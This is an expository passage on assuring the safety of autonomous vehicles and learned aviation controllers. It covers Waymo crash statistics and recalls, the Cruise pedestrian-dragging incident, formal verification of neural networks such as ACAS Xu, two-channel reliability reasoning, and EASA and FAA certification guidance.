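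The company's most recent peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

It is still unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died if humans had driven Waymo's total mileage. Waymo considers that mileage too low to compare deaths separately.

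### The same pattern of crashes

Comparing crash types is a better test of the simulations than comparing crash totals. The next table compares the Chandler simulations with the injury crashes on the road.

| Crash type | Simulated fatal crashes avoided | Injury crashes on the road, Waymo and human drivers | Reduction on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 15 and 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 2 and 72 | 97% |
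| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 7 and 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 9 and 65 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 88 and 169 | 48% |

In both simulation and on public roads, the software avoids most crashes except front-to-rear ones, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes on the road. The totals are also close, since the simulated software avoided 84 of 91 fatal crashes (92%) and the real cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

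This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a confirmed prediction. Scanlon and colleagues warned against reading their results as an overall safety estimate, and they tested software from February 2021 on crashes from one city. Almost any car that obeys traffic law and constantly monitors the road would produce a similar pattern, because it would still be hit from behind. The road data therefore support the simulation's results on how the software drives in ordinary conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that the simulator accurately models the last second before a collision.

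### Failures that reached the road

A fault can go undetected in simulation because the relevant scenario was not tested, because the pass rule accepted the wrong behaviour, or because the simulator modelled the events inaccurately. Public documents rarely show which of these happened.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise paused its operations nationwide (techyes, 2023).

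Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, so the behaviour could have passed a simulation test that rewarded clearing the lane. It is equally possible that Cruise never simulated a person under the car, or that its simulator misrepresented what the sensors would detect there. The collision is consistent with all three explanations. Waymo's two studies would not have revealed this fault either, because they rate a pedestrian's injuries by the speed of the impact, so dragging her afterwards would not change the score.

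Waymo issued a recall in 2025 because its cars had collided with gates and chains. Five years earlier, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* had reported no collisions with fixed objects in 6.1 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, that record was compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 2 million miles. The fleet drove that far each week in 2025, according to Brady (2025). Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, so they exclude a chain across a driveway. Its published studies don't establish whether its other simulations included one.

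**School buses.** In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company's chief safety officer refers to "appropriately slowing and stopping" but gives no technical cause. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo tests basic driving skills in separate scenarios, but it is unclear whether these included a stopped school bus.

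The collision tests count only collisions and injuries, so a car that illegally passes a school bus still meets their standard if it doesn't hit a child. Crash rates don't reflect this fault either, since Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents.

In November 2026 the safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The fleet was also growing, so this doesn't prove that the repair had no effect. But Waymo evaluates every release before using it, so its tests of the repaired software probably missed the remaining fault too.

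In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall notice gives no cause and doesn't mention simulation. Because the car detected the water, poorly simulated sensor data probably don't explain the failure. Either Waymo hadn't simulated deep water on a fast road, or its simulation tests counted slowing down as a safe response. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

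Waymo's cars drove into closed motorway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to its recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). The notice gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognize the zone, or it prioritized avoiding other hazards. The first would be consistent with missing test scenarios or unrealistic simulated sensor data, and the second with missing test scenarios or poor criteria for passing a test. The notice doesn't explain why testing missed either fault.

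Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. When every car runs the same software, one unusual road layout can make many of them fail in succession. Miles driven by such a fleet are therefore not fully independent trials, so the intervals in the crash-rate table may be too narrow for faults of this kind.

Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its robotaxis from the state's motorways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department reported that three robotaxis had entered construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed motorway lanes and police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo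 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes all of the motorway incidents. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

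### Why good road results don't validate the simulator

A low crash rate is evidence about the whole service, and simulation is only one of its safety measures. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in confusing situations, and the company closes roads to its fleet when it learns of a hazard. If these other measures prevent a crash that the simulator missed, the road record improves even though the simulator was wrong.

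The comparison also includes only systems that passed. To check whether the tests distinguish safe software from unsafe software, researchers would need to know how rejected versions would have performed on the road, and no responsible company would release them. The recalls reveal some serious faults that a large simulation programme missed, but nobody outside the company can count the faults it caught, so the recalls don't measure how much the programme reduced risk.

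Developers could make a stronger case by publishing a predicted crash rate for a named software version and service area before deployment, then reporting the actual rate, but few do. Liu and colleagues published such an estimate for the driving software Autoware after testing it in simulation and on a track. The software showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested, and they estimated that it would crash about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

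A predicted crash rate as high as Autoware's would take little driving to check. Measuring a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 crashes, or 32,000 miles at Autoware's estimated rate. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same precision takes about 143 million miles, more than half the distance its driverless cars had driven by June 2026. Waymo would have replaced the software many times before finishing the check.

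## What a formal proof adds and what it assumes

A long record of safe miles, like a large set of simulated runs, leaves open what a vehicle would do in the cases that nobody tried. A formal proof closes this gap for a model of the system. It establishes that

$$f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in X,$$

where $f$ is the model, $\psi$ the requirement and $X$ a stated set of inputs. If the proof holds, a falsification search over $X$ has nothing to find. The statement can concern a neural network alone, or the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the network's next input.

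### Bounding a network by hand

Take a network with two neurons. Its input $x$ is an aircraft's offset from the runway centreline in metres, negative to the left. The neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x),$$

and the output $d = h_1 + h_2$ is the distance from the centreline. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with these weights as their running example. Suppose the requirement is that $d$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. A verifier pushes the whole interval through the network:

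1. As $x$ runs from −1 to 1, $h_1$ stays between 0 and 1.
2. So does $h_2$.
3. Their sum $d$ therefore stays between 0 and 2.

This doesn't yet prove the requirement, because the bound of 2 is above the limit of 1.5. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which no input can cause. The verifier then splits the interval at zero. $h_1$ is 0 for negative $x$ and $h_2$ is 0 for positive $x$, so $d$ is at most 1 in each half. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. Testing a million sampled offsets would also find no violation, but it couldn't rule out a narrow spike between two of them.

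Splitting makes large networks hard to verify. Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice most splits are unnecessary, because fixing the states of a few neurons often determines the rest.

### Following the vehicle through the loop

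Now let the same two neurons steer. The steering command is $u = h_1 - h_2$, which always equals $x$, and each second the aircraft's offset changes to $x - 0.5u$. Every real run halves its offset each second. A simple reachability analysis goes like this:

1. Start with the set of possible offsets, −1 to 1.
2. Bound the command, which also lies between −1 and 1.
3. Bound the next offset, $x - 0.5u$, which gives −1.5 to 1.5.
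4. Check whether this set touches the unsafe region, say more than 2 metres from the centreline. If not, return to step 2 with the new set.

The second round gives offsets from −2.25 to 2.25. This range touches the unsafe region, so the analysis fails to prove the controller safe, even though it is. Step 3 went wrong by combining $x = 1$ with $u = -1$, a pair that never occurs. Better tools keep a formula that links the command to the offset. With $u = x$, the next offset is $0.5x$, and the set shrinks. For a larger network the formula is only approximate, and its errors can build up from one step to the next.

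*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition for closed-loop tools, where one task was to show that a spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another. Simulated runs looked stable, but the bounds computed by the tool CORA grew until they were useless, and no tool solved the task.

### The ACAS X theorem

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that researchers also examined with adaptive stress testing, takes its advice from a computed table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, asked in which encounters a given piece of advice is safe. Their proof works by logical deduction in a theorem prover, not by bounding a network. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem for their first model:

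$$(init \wedge L) \rightarrow [((advisory;\ ?L\ \cup\ skip);\ acc;\ motion)^*]\ nocol.$$

The condition $L$ is true when following the current advice avoids a collision without any further advice. Inside the brackets, the system either issues new advice that satisfies $L$ or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then accelerates and the aircraft move. The star means that these steps repeat any number of times, and $nocol$ means that no collision has occurred. The theorem covers encounters of any length and every position the aircraft pass through, under assumptions such as a limit on the pilot's reaction time.

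Jeannin and colleagues then compared $L$ with the advice that a development version of ACAS X gave, and found encounters where the two conflicted. A search could miss these cases because it has to reach them through a simulated flight, whereas $L$ can be checked for any state in the table. A conflict doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because under $L$ the advice must be safe without later correction, and ACAS X can correct its advice as the encounter develops.

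The stress tests, by contrast, found failures in situations the theorem did not cover. Some involved three aircraft, while the theorem was about one aircraft and one intruder. In others, an intruder suddenly accelerated vertically. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses the second situation by treating the two aircraft as players in a game, so that the intruder can make its own decisions.

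The 2026 competition includes a smaller, neural version of ACAS X that shows how much the pilot model matters. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending. It has to stay more than 100 feet from the intruder vertically for ten seconds.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer |
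|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the networks are safe depends on an assumption about the pilot. A violation there means the aircraft have lost vertical separation by the end of the ten seconds. They are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally at that point, so this isn't yet a near mid-air collision.

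### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs. Its lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics, so developers trained 45 neural networks to replace it. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 neurons, takes the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. The lowest score is the best.

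Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even without a single failure, that number would only bound the failure probability at 2 in a million, and only for encounters drawn from the same model. Katz and colleagues instead asked their tool, Reluplex, whether any input in a given range breaks a property. The tool either returns such an input or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time. These are some of their results:

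| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
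| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even for a distant intruder, and the property had not allowed for this. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. But simulations had already shown it, so the second and last rows are weak evidence that proof finds faults that sampling misses. The third row shows that no input in the stated ranges makes these networks output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead, which sampling could not have established.

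Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so proving it does not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that step to future work combining their method with that of Jeannin and colleagues.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of proof with sampling on 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per pair. In 2017, Reluplex had needed about 110 hours for the 41 proofs in the first row of the table. The property held in 139 pairs and failed in 47. SobolBox, which samples inputs and refines the worst ones, found 43 of the 47 failures and gave one wrong answer.

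Sampling missed four of 47 failures, which is respectable, but it did much worse on 1,080 properties of two small networks that classify sentences. There, SobolBox gave at least 382 "safe" verdicts that the organisers counted as wrong after allowing for tiny rounding differences.

### How far proofs reach in 2025 and 2026

A network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone can prove about it. The largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The best tool settled all 18 of its properties and proved 17, but each property only concerned small changes to the pixels of one picture. Two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design, were harder to verify even though each has fewer than 80,000 parameters. After the benchmark's makers removed the easy cases, the best tool proved 62.5% of the rest.

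Closed-loop proofs still handle only far smaller networks. No controller in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. One is a learned cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons. All four tools proved, in at most 3.2 seconds of computing, that if the car ahead suddenly slows, the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof covers starting gaps of 79 to 100 metres, but only a 0.2 metre-per-second range for each car's speed. An end-to-end driving network that takes in camera images is well beyond these tools.

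Developers can make a controller easier to verify by training it on whole sets of states instead of single points. For a controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary version and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets.

### A taxiing controller that sees images

Image inputs make proofs difficult because they are large and because most combinations of pixel values are noise that no camera would produce. A proof for every possible image would probably fail on images the controller would never receive. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) narrows the set of images with a second neural network, a generator that produces the image a wing camera would take, given the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its angle, and two further numbers that vary the scene. Joining the generator to the controller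 gives one network with four inputs, which existing tools can handle.

The researchers divided the possible positions and angles into 128 × 128 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and followed the aircraft from cell to cell. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image the generator can produce.

To get a proof, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had to shrink colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 in grey and replace its first image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The bigger limit is the generator itself. Boeing's TaxiNet failed at a runway crossing and when the aircraft's shadow was in view, and a proof can't rule out either failure if the generator it relies on never produces images of crossings or shadows.

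Researchers have to test whether the generator produces the right images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) feeds generated and held-out frames to the same perception network and compares the resulting position estimates. Agreement supports the proof for scenes like those in the held-out data, but not for scenes missing from both the generated and held-out frames.

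### The premises of a safety claim

A developer who has a proof still needs at least five further premises to conclude that a vehicle is safe, and each has been false in some published case.

| Premise | A case where it failed | Tests that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The real vehicle moves as the model allows | Three tools proved that a controller steadies a pendulum if it acts every 0.05 seconds; a fourth assumed continuous action and found a failure | Comparing measured motion with the model's bounds |
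| Real inputs stay inside the set | A proof covered a small car starting at rest on a hill; with a tiny starting speed, the controller sometimes failed | Recording inputs in operation |
| The requirement describes what is dangerous | 35 ACAS Xu networks broke a property that turned out to be too strict | Simulating the counterexamples in full and reviewing incidents |
| The installed software computes the same function as the verified network | Some counterexamples in the 2025 competition broke the property on one type of computer but not on another | Running the same inputs through both |
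| The verifier is correct | Two tools reported properties as proved that had hidden counterexamples | Trying the verifier on networks with known faults |

The last row refers to a set of 50 problems, each with a deliberately planted counterexample. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as safe, and CORA wrongly reported 18. Reluplex also lacked a full guarantee, because it used floating-point arithmetic for speed and only checked that the accumulated rounding error stayed small.

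A proof can change what has to be tested, but it doesn't replace testing. Suppose a proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at least 5 m/s². A developer can measure that on a wet track in an afternoon, and software can check for violations while the car drives. This is much easier than testing every situation in which the car might need to brake. For a learned perception system, the assumption might be that the network never misplaces a pedestrian by more than half a metre. Testing that is about as hard as testing the whole car, so the proof saves little work.

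### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Some systems can combine evidence from testing and proof. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, so testing can only support an estimate of its probability of failure. Channel B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. In a car, A could be a learned driving network and B a small emergency-braking program with a formal proof.

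Perfect software, as Rushby defines it in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, will never fail in operation. This requires more than correctness with respect to a written specification, which may itself be flawed.

Call a situation that requires action a demand. Engineers can't simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, because a demand that is difficult for A is often difficult for B too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by using the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

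$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect}).$$

The inequality assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Suppose A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The system then fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes about 3,000 failure-free tests to support the figure for A, but it would take about 300,000 to support the system's figure by testing alone.

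The equality needs an independence condition: once both probabilities are known, A's failure on a demand must carry no information about whether B has a fault. This is plausible, because B's faults, if any, were there before the demand arrived. But nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. Both teams may have worked from the same mistaken requirements, for example. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance to such a mistake:

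| | Probability | A fails | B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared mistake | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 2.5 in a million |
| Shared mistake | 10% | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 302.5 in a million |
| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 32.5 in a million |

The averages for A and B are the same as before, but the bound is now more than three times as high. In *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) derive bounds that don't require the assessor to know how the doubts are linked, but the resulting claims are weaker. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also let B be "quasi-perfect" rather than perfect.

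The 1% is harder to defend than the figure for A because it rests on judgement about the proof and its premises rather than a count of failures. It also depends on B's input. If the braking program takes its distances from the same neural network that A uses, both channels will miss any pedestrian the network misses. B is then certainly imperfect, whatever its proof establishes about the code, and the bound returns to A's 1 in 1,000.

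## Test evidence and formal methods in aviation guidance

Aviation authorities normally approve flight software without giving it a failure probability, because the probabilities that matter are too small to measure. Guidance for large aircraft sets a target probability for each failure condition, meaning each way a failure could affect the flight, and the target is lower for worse effects. The last column of the table applies the $3/n$ rule to hours of flight.

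| Effect of the failure | Target rate per flight hour | Usual assurance level | Failure-free hours needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not avoid such long testing. Models that extrapolate from the faults already found and repaired also need far too much testing. Running several separately written programs helps only if they fail independently, and showing this at such low failure rates would take as long as testing a single program.

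A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times real speed, could produce three billion simulated flight hours in under three and a half years. But the result would hold only for the software version tested and the disturbances assumed.

### Conventional software under DO-178C

Aviation authorities assess software by examining how developers made it. Under DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, developers write requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, test the code against the requirements, and keep records of this work. This approach, called development assurance, becomes stricter from level D to level A. It gives authorities grounds for believing that few serious errors remain, but it does not give them a failure rate.

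One of the checks is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests run. Suppose a program warns the pilot if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. At level A, the tests have to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Three tests do this: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. When no test reaches a piece of code, that suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

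Like line coverage, this check reveals little about a neural network. A typical program uses the same line of code for every neuron, so an image that switches one neuron on and another off exercises both outcomes of that line. One test can therefore achieve full coverage, even at level A. The tester also can't trace a weight to a requirement, so even a measure of neuron activity would not reveal an unwanted function the way unreached code does.

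The DO-333 supplement lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify the method, state its assumptions, and still test the program on the real computer. Before DO-333, Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380. For a neural network, the same kind of proof could show that the code does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the trained weights let the network locate the runway.

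### EASA's limits on learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with a framework it calls learning assurance. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) lists objectives for developers and "anticipated means of compliance", methods EASA expects to accept for showing that a developer has met an objective. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in a certification project.

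EASA notes that authorities don't quantify the reliability of ordinary software, but it wants a learned component's performance measures to give an empirical probability for each relevant failure mode. These probabilities go into the safety assessment of the whole system, so statistical testing has a more direct role for neural networks than for the software they replace.

That role is workable partly because EASA excludes machine learning from the most critical functions. It will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only for items below assurance levels A and B. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D. It also rejects models that continue to learn in service. Developers may not lower the assurance level of an item inside the learned component, so they can't use a hand-written check packaged with a network to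 justify less scrutiny of the network.

### Stability and robustness

Three of the objectives concern unwanted changes in behaviour. LM-11 covers training and requires the developer to analyse what happens when some training examples or labels change, or when training starts from different random weights. If five training runs on almost the same images produced runway detectors that failed in different places, test results for one would be weak evidence about the others.

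Under LM-12, small fluctuations in the finished model's input, such as sensor noise, should not change its output too much anywhere in the operational design domain. LM-13 adds adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera system. EASA also expects tests with inputs from outside the domain and with adversarial inputs, which testers design to disrupt the model rather than derive from its requirements.

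For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but limited to "local evaluations" in the current state of research. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a precise version of such an evaluation. Take an input $X$, a region $\Omega$ of inputs around it, and a lower and an upper limit, $l_i(X)$ and $u_i(X)$, for each output $f_i$. For any other input $Z$ in the region, define

$$g(Z;X) = \max_i \max\big(f_i(Z) - u_i(X),\ l_i(X) - f_i(Z)\big).$$

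The model is stable around $X$ if

$$\max_{Z \in \Omega} g(Z;X) \le 0.$$

Suppose, for example, that a network predicts a braking distance of 1,000 metres and the limits are 950 and 1,050. If a verifier proves that every input in the region gives a prediction between 970 and 1,045 metres, then $g$ is at most $\max(1045-1050,\ 950-970) = -5$, and the property holds. This proves only that the prediction stays within the limits across the region. The aircraft could still need 1,200 metres to stop, which would make the prediction dangerously low.

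Covering a whole domain takes many such regions. If each proof covers a tenth of the range of every input, a network with five inputs needs $10^5$ proofs, which a computer could probably manage. A network whose input is a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels would need $10^{128}$. EASA's description is therefore too pessimistic for small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, but accurate for networks that process images.

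ForMuLA, a partnership between EASA and Collins Aerospace, studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Besides stability, engineers can require that the estimate never rises when the signs of wear increase. This requirement follows from physics and takes one line to write. The case is better suited to proof than runway detection, because no comparable rule defines a runway in terms of pixels.

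EASA also suggests using formal tools to find failures. An optimisation program can search for an input that makes the model fail, and the developer can then add that input to the training data. This is falsification that uses the network's weights. Retraining on such inputs may not help much, since known failures were less useful than ordinary images for retraining TaxiNet. EASA warns that repeated corrections may require a new test set.

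### Generalisation bounds

A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new data as it did in development. LM-04 requires developers to put a number on the possible difference, called a generalisation bound, and LM-14 requires them to check it with test data. One classical bound that EASA quotes says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

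where $n$ is the number of training examples. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns the type of model could fit. With $d = 10{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.23. A network with 1% errors in training might then make up to 24% in use. Bringing the difference down to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples, and large networks usually have a far higher $d$.

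EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime it points to bounds based on a separate test set, which don't depend on the complexity of the model. A standard one, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the excess of the true error rate over the measured rate to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ now counts test examples. For 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, that is 1.2 percentage points. If the network makes no errors at all on them, the $3/n$ rule gives a tighter limit of 0.03%.

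Even a 0.03% limit would allow about 11 wrong images per flight hour in a camera system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Downstream software may filter out isolated errors, but errors tend to occur in successive images because the view hardly changes between them. The developer therefore has to test sequences of images as well as individual ones.

Both bounds also assume that the data come from the conditions the aircraft will meet. EASA says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope (the speeds, altitudes and loads the aircraft is designed for). It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate a slower but accurate calculation. All of their test data may come from that calculation, which is sensible because the calculation defines the right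 answer. A runway detector has no such reference, and its error rate would be meaningless if it were tested on unrealistic simulated runways.

### Completeness of the data and the tests

LM-16 requires developers to confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model. The tests have to cover all its requirements, and the performance evaluation has to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This pairwise rule would probably have exposed one of TaxiNet's faults, since the aircraft's shadow caused trouble when an afternoon flight coincided with a clear sky. It would have been less certain to expose the problem at the runway crossing, which affected about 150 metres of the runway. A test grid with positions 400 metres apart would have had only about a 38% chance of including a position in that stretch.

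For stability, LM-16 is stricter and requires coverage of the whole domain. Testing can't literally cover every value of a continuous input, and local proofs can't cover every possible image. The developer therefore has to argue that results from tested cases also hold for untested ones, and LM-16 doesn't specify what would justify that argument.

The data need to be complete too. One way to check is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals and count the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million combinations, so a typical data set would leave most of them empty. MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine learning in aviation, studied this problem for EASA. According to EASA, the project found that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert work and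 judgement.

The project's first public report describes tools that can help:

- Principal component analysis compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them. Empty areas may indicate missing cases.
- Graph-based analysis counts how often combinations of features occur, for data with few dimensions.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for parts of the data that are so varied that they probably need more examples.
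- Sample-wise similarity compares one data set with another, such as the test set with the training set.

Like scenario catalogues, these tools miss conditions that nobody recorded or listed. The plots could also hide small details. An aircraft's shadow changes only part of an image, so a two-dimensional plot might show no gap even if the data lack shadows.

EASA also wants the data to be representative, meaning that each condition appears as often as it does in real flights. This makes completeness harder to achieve. If one landing in 1,000 takes place in fog, a representative set of 10,000 images from different landings has about ten with fog, too few for a useful error rate. A set spread evenly over all weather types would have enough, but its overall error rate would not apply to real flights. A developer can measure the error rate in each condition and weight the rates by how often the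 conditions occur. Those weights come from a model of future flights, which introduces the same error as an assumed traffic distribution does for cars.

### Preserving properties after conversion

Engineers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware. They may change the file format, remove the parts needed only for training, and store numbers with fewer digits. IMP-06 requires them to verify that these steps preserve the properties they established earlier. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as formal ones, which is a stronger position than it takes on robustness. But elsewhere in the same paper, EASA mentions running the same test set through both versions and comparing the results, so a developer might argue that tests are enough.

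Proof suits this task better than it suits adverse weather, because the requirement doesn't mention the outside world. If $f$ is the trained network, $\tilde f$ the converted one and $\varepsilon$ the permitted difference, the claim is

$$|f(\mathbf{x}) - \tilde f(\mathbf{x})| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in X.$$

For one neuron, the proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose the neuron adds up 100 inputs between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight, and the conversion changes every weight by at most 0.001. The sum then changes by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, whatever the inputs are. In a deep network, later layers can enlarge the difference, so this simple bound may become too loose, and a verifier then has to compute a tighter one.

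Test sets are a poor way to look for conversion errors. Rounding matters most on inputs where the network is close to switching between two answers, and a test set may contain few of them.

After conversion, EASA still requires tests on the target computer, and then tests with the component connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors. A proof about the network alone wouldn't reveal that a camera delivers its images late.

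### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a less detailed approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which sets out principles rather than objectives for each stage of training and testing. The roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience from them. The FAA also plans to rely on industry standards where possible.

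The most relevant of these is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. It describes a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning. The first edition concentrates on supervised models that don't change after training. The document was still in preparation in 2024, when EASA said it would use the group's progress to complete its own means of compliance.

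According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon belonged to the group that helped EASA develop its first proposed rules on AI. Because the FAA was involved, American and European practice may converge.

### From concept paper to proposed rules

EASA published that proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It would turn the concept paper's ideas into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance, and would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The main change would be in legal standing, because a developer could then cite a means of compliance that EASA had formally adopted instead of one it only anticipated.

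The technical scope resembles that of Issue 02. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI are to follow. A controller that learned to fly by trial and error would therefore remain outside the first set of rules.

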